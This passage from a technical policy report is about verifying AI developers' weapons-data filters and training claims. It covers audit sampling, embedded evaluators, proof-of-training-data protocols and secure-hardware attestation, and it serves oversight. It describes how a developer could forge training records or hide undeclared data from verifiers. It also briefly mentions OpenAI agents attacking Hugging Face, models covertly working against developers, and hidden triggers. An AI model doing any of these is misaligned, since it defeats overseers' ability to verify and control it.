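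The developer's final check on the output would be hard to keep up at commercial scale. EleutherAI's staff looked at the flagged documents before releasing a summary to the evaluator. OpenMined puts the number of flagged documents at roughly 60, although the percentages imply up to 140 if no two of the three searches returned the same document. On a corpus of 10 billion documents, a search that returned 0.03% would flag three million, so the developer could approve only counts and small samples.

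In the demonstration, the evaluator had to trust that EleutherAI ran the approved query on the promised data. A dishonest company could run it on a cleaner copy, and OpenMined lists a way to prove that this hasn't happened as future work. Until then, an auditor can make cheating harder by having the query also count things it can check elsewhere, such as pages from a public web crawl that the developer says it used.

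OpenMined's later pilots tested models, not training data. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, staff from the UK institute and Anthropic helped test an open model, which stood in for Anthropic's own, on the institute's biology dataset. The test ran inside hardware that kept both sides' material private. The published demonstration on training data is therefore still a small one between partners who wanted it to succeed.

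### How many documents to read

Counting by program finds only what the program looks for, so specialists also have to read a random sample of what the filter kept. Let *p* be the hazardous share of the kept documents. The chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*pn*),

which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. That is where the 3/*n* rule of thumb comes from, and it holds with 95% confidence.

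In the worked example of a 10-billion-document corpus, the filter left 5,000 hazardous documents, or about 5 in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, an inspector would have to read 3 ÷ (5/10,000,000), or 6 million, randomly chosen documents and find none that are hazardous. At two minutes each, that is 200,000 hours of reading, or about a century of full-time work for one specialist.

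A sample of six million documents would usually not be enough to confirm an honest developer's figure either. If the true rate is exactly 5 in 10 million, the sample contains three hazardous documents on average, and the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even one find would put the upper limit above the developer's claimed rate. To show that the true rate is at most double the claim, the auditor would need about 12 million documents and would expect to find six hazardous ones.

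Inspectors can read far fewer documents if they sample those that scored just below the filter's threshold. If, as before, 4,000 of the 5,000 missed hazardous documents are among the 1% of kept documents that scored highest, a sample of 75,000 from that group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. One person could read that many in little more than a year. A sample of 400,000 would turn up about 16, enough to estimate that the group contains between 2,300 and 6,500 hazardous documents.

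The saving depends on the assumption that most missed documents score just below the threshold, which fails for kinds of text absent from the classifier's training data. In the example, the other 9.9 billion kept documents include 1,000 hazardous ones, and a random sample of 100,000 from the 9.9 billion has a 99% chance of containing none. An auditor who found none still could not rule out almost 300,000 hazardous documents in that group. Without the assumption, the auditor's limit for the whole corpus has hardly improved.

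A two-stage filter is harder to audit because its classifier scores only the documents that the first stage flags. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier, for instance, never scored the 92% of documents that the keyword list had cleared. An auditor who sorted by score would see only the other 8%, and could miss whole kinds of hazardous text that the keyword list failed to flag. To check for this, the auditor could run the classifier on a random sample of the cleared documents, perhaps one in a hundred, and read those with the highest scores.

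A second detector tests the assumption better. The auditor builds one that works differently from the developer's filter, for example a language model that uses the policy to classify documents in several languages. The developer runs it on part of the raw corpus, specialists confirm which flagged documents are correct matches, and the auditor checks whether the filter removed each confirmed document. If the filter had removed 380 of 400 confirmed documents, its recall would be about 95%, with a range of 92 to 97%.

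The second detector only has to find a representative sample of the hazardous documents, so OpenMined's influenza search would have been good enough despite its recall of 0.57. Its precision was 0.21, so specialists would have had to read about 1,900 documents to confirm 400 hazardous ones. The method overstates the filter's recall if the filter and the second detector tend to miss the same documents, and it requires the developer to keep the documents that the filter removed.

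The auditor, not the developer, should choose which documents to read, by picking them at random from a complete index of the corpus. A "representative sample" prepared by the developer can leave out a troublesome source even if no one intends to deceive.

A language model could take over much of the reading. *Auditor in a box*, a post on LessWrong, proposes running an open-source model inside secure hardware, so that an outside auditor can repeatedly check a laboratory's internal practice and verify which code ran the checks. The auditor would first have to measure the model's mistakes on documents that specialists had labelled. Researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after their July attack on Hugging Face delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand",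 according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Judging a single document is easier than reconstructing an incident, so a model may do better at this.

### Code, logs, test sets and staff

Sampling measures the leakage, but to explain it, an auditor needs access to the records and people behind the filter. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, writes in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that evaluators will sometimes need at least documentation, data, code and models, and may need information about how the developer governs its work. Outside reviewers already see comparable material in other industries. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that EU reviews of high-risk medical devices often cover algorithms and training data.

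An auditor who has the filter's code can run it on documents of their choosing. They might translate a passage that the filter removes, rewrite it in everyday language or split it into short pieces, and see which versions get through. The code also shows how the filter handles documents it cannot read. If it keeps them, badly scanned PDFs may have entered the corpus unfiltered.

Logs are the best evidence on coverage. A pipeline normally records how many documents went into each step and how many came out. The auditor can compare those counts with the list of files that the training run loaded. A file that appears in the training run but not in the filter's logs probably skipped the filter. Dates in the logs can also show whether the developer changed the threshold partway through, in which case a single recall figure would describe only part of the corpus. A developer can edit its own logs,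 so they are more convincing when they match the auditor's samples.

For labelled test sets, the main question is how the developer found the documents. An auditor who traced the source of each part of a set would catch a flaw like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the keyword list had already flagged the test pages. A few outside specialists could also label a hundred of the same documents without seeing the developer's labels. If the labels often disagreed, the policy would be too vague for any accuracy figure to mean much.

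Engineers know things the files do not record, such as which datasets arrived late or whether somebody switched the filter off for a rushed run. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Interviews work poorly if the developer picks who may talk. Assessors from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

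Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Under such terms, interviews are mainly useful for deciding which logs or samples to look at next.

### What government institutes have done

The UK AI Security Institute has done more on data filtering than any other government body discussed here. It provided the dataset, early advice and introductions for OpenMined's demonstration, and collaborated with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford on *Deep Ignorance*. Some of its staff later worked with Maiwald on filtered protein models.

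In each of these projects, the researchers either built the filtered models themselves or worked with a corpus assembled for the purpose. That let them measure filtering properly and gave the institute's staff experience that an auditor would need, but the researchers were not checking another organisation's claim.

The published work described so far from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concerns finished models, as with its cyber tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that CAISI, METR and Apollo Research lack the time and model access needed for rigorous testing. An institute that struggles to get enough time with a model is unlikely to have had free use of its training corpus.

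None of these projects checked a commercial developer's filter. A government institute in any country could have done so in confidence, so a company that says a government has reviewed its filter may be telling the truth. A reader should ask which institute did the review and whether its staff saw the corpus or only tested the model.

The hardest judgement in a weapons filter is whether the policy covers the right material, and some of the knowledge needed for that is secret. Government specialists would have an advantage as auditors because they can compare the policy with classified assessments, which private auditors usually cannot do. The specialists could report that the policy has no serious gaps without saying what they compared it with, but the public would then have to trust the government auditors as well as the company.

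### Whether embedded evaluators will see the training data

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". In 2024 the NTIA had reported a suggestion from a member of the public that AI auditing could follow the example of the New York Federal Reserve, which places teams inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic now makes a similar comparison to bank supervision, while conceding that it is imperfect.

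One outside evaluator, METR, can probably inspect Anthropic's corpus and filter, at least in principle. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Training data is not among them, except for any part that consists of customer data. According to Clubic, Anthropic also said in its announcement that evaluators need access that extends to training and safeguards.

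METR may still not inspect the pretraining corpus or the weapons filter. None of the programme's reported terms assigns it either task, and assessing a filter takes biosecurity specialists. SecureBio, Anthropic's evaluator with that expertise, has much less access. It is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

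SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. This access would help it judge what the model learned, but not what was in the corpus. To inspect the corpus, METR's staff could draw the samples and read the logs, while SecureBio's specialists could judge the documents on Anthropic's premises.

Such a check would also show which of Anthropic's released models, if any, went through a weapons filter. METR could probably find this out in an afternoon, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its practices.

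Anthropic can still require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on a review that began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

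This reason is weaker for a filter's recall or removal rate. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company cannot share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. A cautious reviewer at the company could apply that label to almost any figure about the corpus.

OpenAI's programme looks less promising. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI says assessors receive access to resources such as source code and "training and evaluation data", but only as each evaluation requires. None of the four evaluations is about weapons.

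| Developer and assessor | Subject | Stated access to training data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Not among the stated exceptions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | None stated |
| Anthropic: Accenture's Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | None stated |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | "Relevant training data" |
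| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records of the model's attempts at tasks in that run |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without details |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests after pretraining | Transcripts from earlier training runs |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the OpenAI announcement that gives the terms for Apollo and METR. Apollo is the only assessor at OpenAI whose terms mention training data in general, and it is assessing whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. The relevant material is mostly reinforcement learning tasks. Nobody has asked its six people to examine a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens as well, and they could not do so in their four months.

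Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but he judges that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the partners, likewise states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, criticises the company's right to approve the members of several research teams. OpenAI replied to NPR, in the report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

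The companies mainly worry that evaluators with deeper access will carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion in October included having laboratory staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from serving two laboratories at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The first measure could work for a filter audit, since an employee watching specialists read random documents does not affect what they find. The second would be a bigger problem, because few people can judge weapons-relevant biology and several developers would need the same ones.

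A filter audit also requires less access than the assessments OpenAI has already agreed to. It needs approved queries, the filter's code and logs, a room where specialists can read samples, and a few interviews, but no unreleased model. An assessor who already has access at OpenAI could request the audit as an addition. Transluce's six-week pilot, due to start in early December, concerns other matters, but its terms allow Transluce to request more access and report publicly what OpenAI approved or declined. If other assessors secured the same right and asked to see the filter, they could at least tell the public whether OpenAI had agreed.

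## Proving which data produced a model by commitments and partial re-running

A clean corpus is no evidence about the released model if the developer trained that model on something else. The developer can link the two by committing to a dataset before training and then letting someone check that training on it produces the released weights.

### Committing to the corpus

The developer first computes a cryptographic hash of every document. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint.

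The fingerprints of 10 billion documents would fill 320 gigabytes, so the developer combines them in a Merkle tree. A program joins each neighbouring pair of fingerprints and hashes the result, which halves their number. After 34 rounds, one 32-byte fingerprint is left, called the root. Altering, adding or dropping any document changes the root, so publishing it commits the developer to the whole corpus without revealing any of it.

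If an auditor later asks for document number 4,312,907,155, the developer hands over the document and the 34 fingerprints that the program joined to its branch on the way up to the root. The auditor repeats the 34 hashes and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the document was in the corpus when the developer published the root. The evaluator in OpenMined's demonstration had to take the contents of the corpus on trust.

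The developer can also commit to the raw corpus and the filter's code. An auditor could then pick raw documents at random, run the filter on them, and check that those that pass appear in the tree for the filtered corpus.

The date matters because a developer that published the root after training could compute it from a clean corpus assembled for the purpose. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which sketches how to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, suggests that developers commit to their training batches and settings at the start. They would then commit without knowing what the verifier will check.

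A dated commitment to a training corpus shows only that the corpus existed on that date. To show that the developer trained on it, someone has to repeat some of the training.

### Re-running parts of the training

Each step of training computes new weights from the current ones and the next batch of text. If the starting weights, the order of the documents and the settings are fixed, each step should have only one possible result. The developer therefore also commits to checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and the training program's internal state. A verifier picks two checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the training between them on the committed documents and compares the result with the later one.

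*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this method to settle who owns a model. The developer reveals the model's weights at regular intervals in training and lists the data used in each interval. The verifier re-runs a few segments and accepts weights close enough to the reported ones, because hardware adds noise. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes attacks that always produce a forged record the verifier accepts, using less computation than real training.

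A forged record would be particularly useful to a developer that wanted to hide hazardous text. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery makes it appear that a model both was and was not trained on certain examples, which in effect deletes them from its training set.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), took on a harder problem, which they call proof of training data. The verifier has to accept an honest record with high probability and reject any record that names a different dataset. Proof of learning only has to stop cheats who want to spend less than real training costs. A developer hiding data might gladly spend more, so the newer protocol has to withstand anyone with a feasible amount of computation. It works as follows:

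1. The developer hashes every document and computes a seed, *s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*), where H is the hash function, ∘ joins the pieces and *r* is a short random number that the developer picks.
2. A public random-number generator turns *s* into the starting weights and the order of the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
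4. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the order.
5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment, then re-runs the suspicious ones and a few others chosen at random.

The seed blocks two known forgeries. Without it, a dishonest developer could choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or invent documents that push the weights in a chosen direction. Because the seed depends on the data, editing a single document changes the starting weights and reshuffles the training order, so the developer cannot predict what the weights will be when the model trains on an invented document.

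The cheap tests rely on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a document *d* and weights *W*, they measure

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*.

*M* should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment that contains *d*. The verifier checks this for 1% of each segment's documents. The tests need losses for four samples of that size. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the tests use 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%, of the original run's compute. Re-running segments takes additional compute.

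The researchers tried four attacks on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they had trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments.

| Attack | What the cheat does | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins checkpoints from two separate runs | The weights jump, and later checkpoints show no memorisation of earlier segments |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memorisation of their own segments |
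| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared documents | Too few of the sampled documents show memorisation |
| Addition | Also trains on undeclared documents | The weights change more than in neighbouring segments, and re-running gives a different result |

Secretly adding data is the attack that matters most for a filtering claim, and memorisation tests cannot detect it because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared documents. Choi and colleagues tested it by adding either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to a single segment. Both additions made the weights change noticeably more than usual, though even the smaller one was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run. The researchers acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape their defences. They also suggest that a dishonest developer might disguise an addition by secretly lowering the learning rate,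 which controls how far each step moves the weights.

The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training and the developer cannot hash it in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this among the protocol's limits. For a model like Beam, the proof would not cover a substantial part of the training.

### Why re-running rarely gives identical weights

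Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding the last two first gives 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

Graphics chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips split up the work differently. Badash and colleagues describe a short multiplication that gives 0.0020 on Nvidia's A100 chip and 0 on its L40S. Training software adds to the variation by choosing routines based on how fast they run. Spreading the model over a different number of chips also changes the order of the additions.

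Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same data and seed, and the weights drifted steadily apart as small differences accumulated. A verifier therefore has to either tolerate some difference, which a dishonest developer could exploit, or demand an exact match and reject honest developers.

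Most training software has a deterministic mode that gives identical results on the same machine. The widely used PyTorch library guarantees this only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly treat deterministic training as standard practice, although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. Such developers could probably repeat their own training steps exactly, but an auditor with different chips could not.

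To make results match across different chips, Srivastava and colleagues trained with more digits than the model needs and rounded after each operation. Two chips still sometimes round a borderline value in opposite directions, so the developer logs which way it rounded in those cases and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor repeats the whole run, and both sides put their checkpoints in Merkle trees. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the trees to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge then re-runs only the short stretch of training that led to that checkpoint. The researchers had not yet adapted the method to training on many machines at once.

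A newer approach is to make every chip do the arithmetic in the same way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Gensyn wrote operations that add numbers in one fixed order on all supported hardware, then used them to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They published the model's data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, and Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will together cover the whole run.

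*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the order of addition. It uses a 4-bit format whose numbers are so short that most sums are exact in any order. The software checks which sums are certain to be exact and recomputes the others. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips.

| Method | Where results match exactly | Reported cost to the developer |
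|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode | Same hardware and software | Up to 37.9% lower speed in *DASH* |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia chip | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, and about 20 MB of logs per step for a small model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia and Apple graphics chips, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times the training time, according to Rhyner and colleagues |
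| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia chips, and different ways of dividing the work | 11.8 to 60.5% more time per step with larger inputs |

Badash and colleagues need the developer to tell them only which chip it used. Their program runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, the matrix multiplication of three generations of Nvidia chips. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but an exact replay of a whole training step would also have to reproduce the other operations.

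### The odds of finding hidden data

When results match bit for bit, one undeclared document is enough to change the outcome of a segment. A verifier who re-runs that segment will notice, so what matters is the chance of picking it. If the developer altered a share *f* of the segments and the verifier re-runs *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

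If a developer alters 1% of a run's segments, checking 300 random segments will detect the change 95% of the time. But a developer could hide a damaging amount of text in far less than 1% of a run. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, attacked their filtered models with about 305 million tokens of biology papers.

Suppose a run of 10 trillion tokens takes a million steps of 10 million tokens each, and the verifier can re-run any single step. The 305 million tokens would fill about 30 steps, or 0.003% of the run. The same 300 checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding one of those steps. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to re-run about 98,000 steps, nearly a tenth of the run. Longer segments don't reduce the computation needed. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding a single altered segment, but would require repeating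 3% of the training.

The best way for a developer to hide text in the training data depends on how precise the checks are. If the text were spread evenly, each step would contain only about 305 tokens of it. An exact re-run of any one step would expose the text, but a verifier who allowed for hardware noise would probably miss it in every step. Against exact checks, a cheating developer would do better to pack the text into as few steps as possible.

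In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) make many more checks practical by running them on the developer's own machines during training. At every step, their software records a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights and the training program's state. Once these are recorded, a random draw that depends on them decides whether to replay the step. The software replays about 1% of steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system added at most 19% to the training time.

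In the example, that would mean about 10,000 checks instead of 300, and would raise the chance of catching 30 altered steps to 26%. Liu and Sharma report that their method would almost certainly detect any meaningful amount of poisoned data, but they spread their attacks evenly over the run. They also found that the statistical tests by Choi and colleagues cannot reliably detect added data.

Liu and Sharma's system requires a trustworthy program to run on an untrusted developer's machines. They disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour. Secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs could make that assumption easier to accept.

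### What the proof takes for granted

Even a verifier who re-ran every step would depend on several other conditions:

- **The starting weights contain no earlier training.** *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a developer could train on private data first and then on the declared data. Deriving the starting weights from a seed, as Choi and colleagues do, prevents this.
- **The training program contains no data.** A developer could hide text in the code itself, so Liu and Sharma measure the program's size.
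- **The record runs all the way to the released weights.** Otherwise a developer could add hazardous text in a later stage that it had not declared.
- **Someone competent has inspected the committed documents.** *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal to use hashes in this way, notes that it guarantees only that the developer used the data it provided. Those data can still be hazardous.
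- **The verifier has the access and the hardware.** The protocol by Choi and colleagues requires the developer to share its data, weights and code. They suggest doing the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. They also propose that a verifier without enough chips ask the developer to repeat a segment and save checkpoints more often, until the pieces are small enough to check.

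Storage is also an obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of Beam's weights takes a terabyte, not counting the training program's internal state. Saving a checkpoint at each of a million steps would take a million terabytes, so Liu and Sharma record small fingerprints and discard the rest.

### Using the weights to decide where to look

A verifier can improve the odds of catching hidden text by choosing carefully which segments to re-run, and could start with those near the end of training. Banaei and colleagues found that a document's effect fades as training continues, so a developer would gain more by adding hidden text late. The verifier should keep any such preference secret, since the developer could otherwise hide the text in other segments.

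The checkpoints offer better clues about which segments to re-run. A verifier could measure each checkpoint's loss on specialist text that the filter should have removed. Ordinary training on biology would lower this loss gradually, whereas 30 steps packed with weapons-relevant papers should lower it abruptly. The verifier would re-run the segment with the abrupt drop. Testing 1,000 checkpoints on a million tokens each would take about 0.003% of the computation of a 10-trillion-token run. Choi and colleagues include a similar check with ordinary held-out text but did not try it with hazardous text.

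This check would be strongest when the text is packed into a few steps, because the drop in loss is then easier to see and random re-running is more likely to miss the text. If the text is spread out, an exact random check is more likely to hit it. Even small additions should show up if they do enough to undo the filter. The 100,000 tokens of medical articles that undid Glarou and Jaggi's filter would fit easily into one step, but a loss test would have detected the change because the model's loss on such articles recovered.

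If a re-run doesn't match the developer's checkpoint, the developer could blame a faulty chip. The verifier can test that explanation by comparing the two checkpoints, which should differ only in the disputed training. If the developer's checkpoint is clearly better at predicting papers on dangerous pathogens and no better at anything else, a hardware fault is very unlikely to be the cause. Banaei and colleagues found that membership tests on groups of documents also work best with this kind of exact comparison.

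The loss test can still miss text on a subject that the verifier didn't think to include, such as a single production method. It can also miss knowledge that the model reveals only in response to a secret trigger. In both cases the verifier has to rely on random re-runs, which are unlikely to find one altered step in a million.

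## Proof by secure hardware and zero-knowledge methods

A verifier who re-runs training needs the data, the code and the weights, the things developers least want to share. Two other techniques let a developer prove that it ran a particular computation while keeping the inputs private. With secure hardware, a chip signs a record of what it ran, so the verifier has to trust the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead, but they take far more computation.

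### Attesting a filter run

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The chip encrypts the area's memory, so even someone who controls the machine's operating system cannot read or alter what runs there. When a program loads, the chip computes a hash of its code and can later sign a short report containing that hash and the program's results. The manufacturer certifies the signing key, which never leaves the chip. An outsider who checks the signature and recognises the hash knows which program produced the results.

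Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used secure hardware to attest facts about datasets and models. One of their programs takes a dataset, computes a property such as the ratio of men to women, and signs the result together with the dataset's hash. Earlier work, *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023), tried to do this without special hardware. In one version, the verifier trains many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, and learns to tell the two groups apart from their first layer. In another, the developer splits the data into secret shares and sends them to two servers, so that neither server sees the data. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues object that the second approach requires retraining the model for every verification.

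Nobody appears to have published an attested weapons filter, but the same design would work for one:

1. The developer commits to the raw corpus by publishing its root, and gives a protected program the corpus, the filter code, the classifier and the threshold.
2. The program hashes each document as it loads it into protected memory and checks the hash against the root. If it checked the file first and loaded it later, a dishonest owner could swap the file in between.
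3. The program runs the filter and builds a new Merkle tree from the documents that pass.
4. The chip signs a report with both roots, the hashes of the code and classifier, the threshold, and the number of documents in and out.

For the 10-billion-document corpus in the earlier example, the signed report would list 10,000,000,000 documents received, 50,094,500 removed and 9,949,905,500 kept. Readers could then trust the 0.5% removal rate without seeing any documents. They would still need to know what the developer counted as its raw corpus, since adding junk to it would raise the number removed.

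Readers also cannot judge how well a classifier works from its hash. An auditor could test the classifier privately, then publish its hash with the measured recall. The developer could then keep the classifier secret and still prove that it used the one the auditor tested. Duddu and colleagues likewise combine hardware reports with certificates from trusted outsiders.

*PAL*M* (2026) extends property attestation to graphics chips, large datasets and generative models. It uses incremental multiset hashes, which a program can update as it adds documents in any order. The hashes of two collections combine into the hash of both together, so an outsider could check that the kept and removed documents together make up the raw corpus.

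Running the filter this way should cost little extra. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection slowed well-configured language models by about 1 to 3% on Nvidia's B200 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, which gives them an interest in reporting low figures, and they measured text generation, not document classification. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries on the older H100. Even at 7%, protection would add about $35,000 to the roughly $500,000 cost of filtering a corpus the size of Beam's. Keeping the slowdown small depends on careful software setup, since Asad and Grunseid measured a 35 to 39% loss on a single chip with an unmodified serving program.

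A developer can also split filtering across many machines that don't need to communicate, because a small classifier fits on one chip and scores each document separately. Each machine signs a report for its share of the corpus, and a final program combines the roots.

### Attesting the training run

The training program works the same way, except that the developer builds the filtered corpus's root into it. The program rejects any document outside the corpus's tree. When training ends, the chip signs the root along with hashes of the training code, the starting weights and the finished weights. If the root matches the one in the filter's report, the verifier knows that the finished weights were trained on the filtered corpus.

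Midtraining and fine-tuning need reports too, and the starting weights in each report must match the final weights in the previous one. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can hash the file and compare the hash with the last report.

The guarantee holds only if the training program has no other way to obtain text. The software that Duddu and colleagues used checks the hashes of files that a developer marks as "trusted", but not of files marked as "allowed". An auditor would have to look for allowed files, network connections and text hidden in the code. Reinforcement learning with web search is as hard to check this way as it is by re-running the training.

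A hardware report covers everything the program read, so unlike statistical tests, it can support the claim that a developer did not use certain data. It also covers every step, so a developer cannot alter a few steps and rely on random checks to miss them.

Scale is the main obstacle. The largest model Duddu and colleagues trained had 14.7 million parameters and ran on an ordinary processor. The protected area can include Nvidia's newer GPUs, but they have to encrypt everything that leaves the chip. Training produces a lot of this traffic because the chips repeatedly exchange partial results and add them up.

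In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training steps on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages cut this to 3.03 times. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of only 10 to 13% on eight B200 chips, with models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters. The difference is probably partly because larger models spend more of each step computing, so encryption takes a smaller share. The two teams also divided the work among the chips differently.

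Asad and Grunseid's result covers a single machine, and training a large model takes many. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would be about 30 years on one eight-chip machine. Protected mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card, so data moving between machines has to pass through both machines' main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this detour slows training. They expect a newer standard for connecting devices to remove the detour, but their system does not support that standard yet.

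The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also warns that the overhead can be substantial, especially for data-intensive training. Many developers may also lack suitable chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that only the newest platforms fully protect both the main processor and the GPU. It says it is unrealistic to expect these platforms to be widely available soon, because companies replace GPUs slowly.

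*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a system that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, built with the security company Mithril Security. AICert uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of a server's firmware and critical files as the server starts, then links the training procedure and data to the resulting weights. Unlike a trusted execution environment, the chip does not shield the memory of a running program, so it protects less against someone who controls the machine.

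AICert is a proof of concept that no third party has audited. It covers fine-tuning but not training from scratch, and it runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It works only with data that is publicly available online, so it does not yet help developers whose training data is private.

### Trusting the chip

If a hardware manufacturer certified a false key, willingly or under government pressure, whoever held the key could sign reports for training runs that never happened. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this risk makes secure hardware a poor basis for international agreements, because a handful of companies own the designs. They estimate that chips built specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

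Companies usually buy this protection to keep their data safe from the cloud provider that owns the machine. In a filtering claim, the person trying to cheat may be the developer itself, with the machine in its own building. Several kinds of weakness matter more in that situation:

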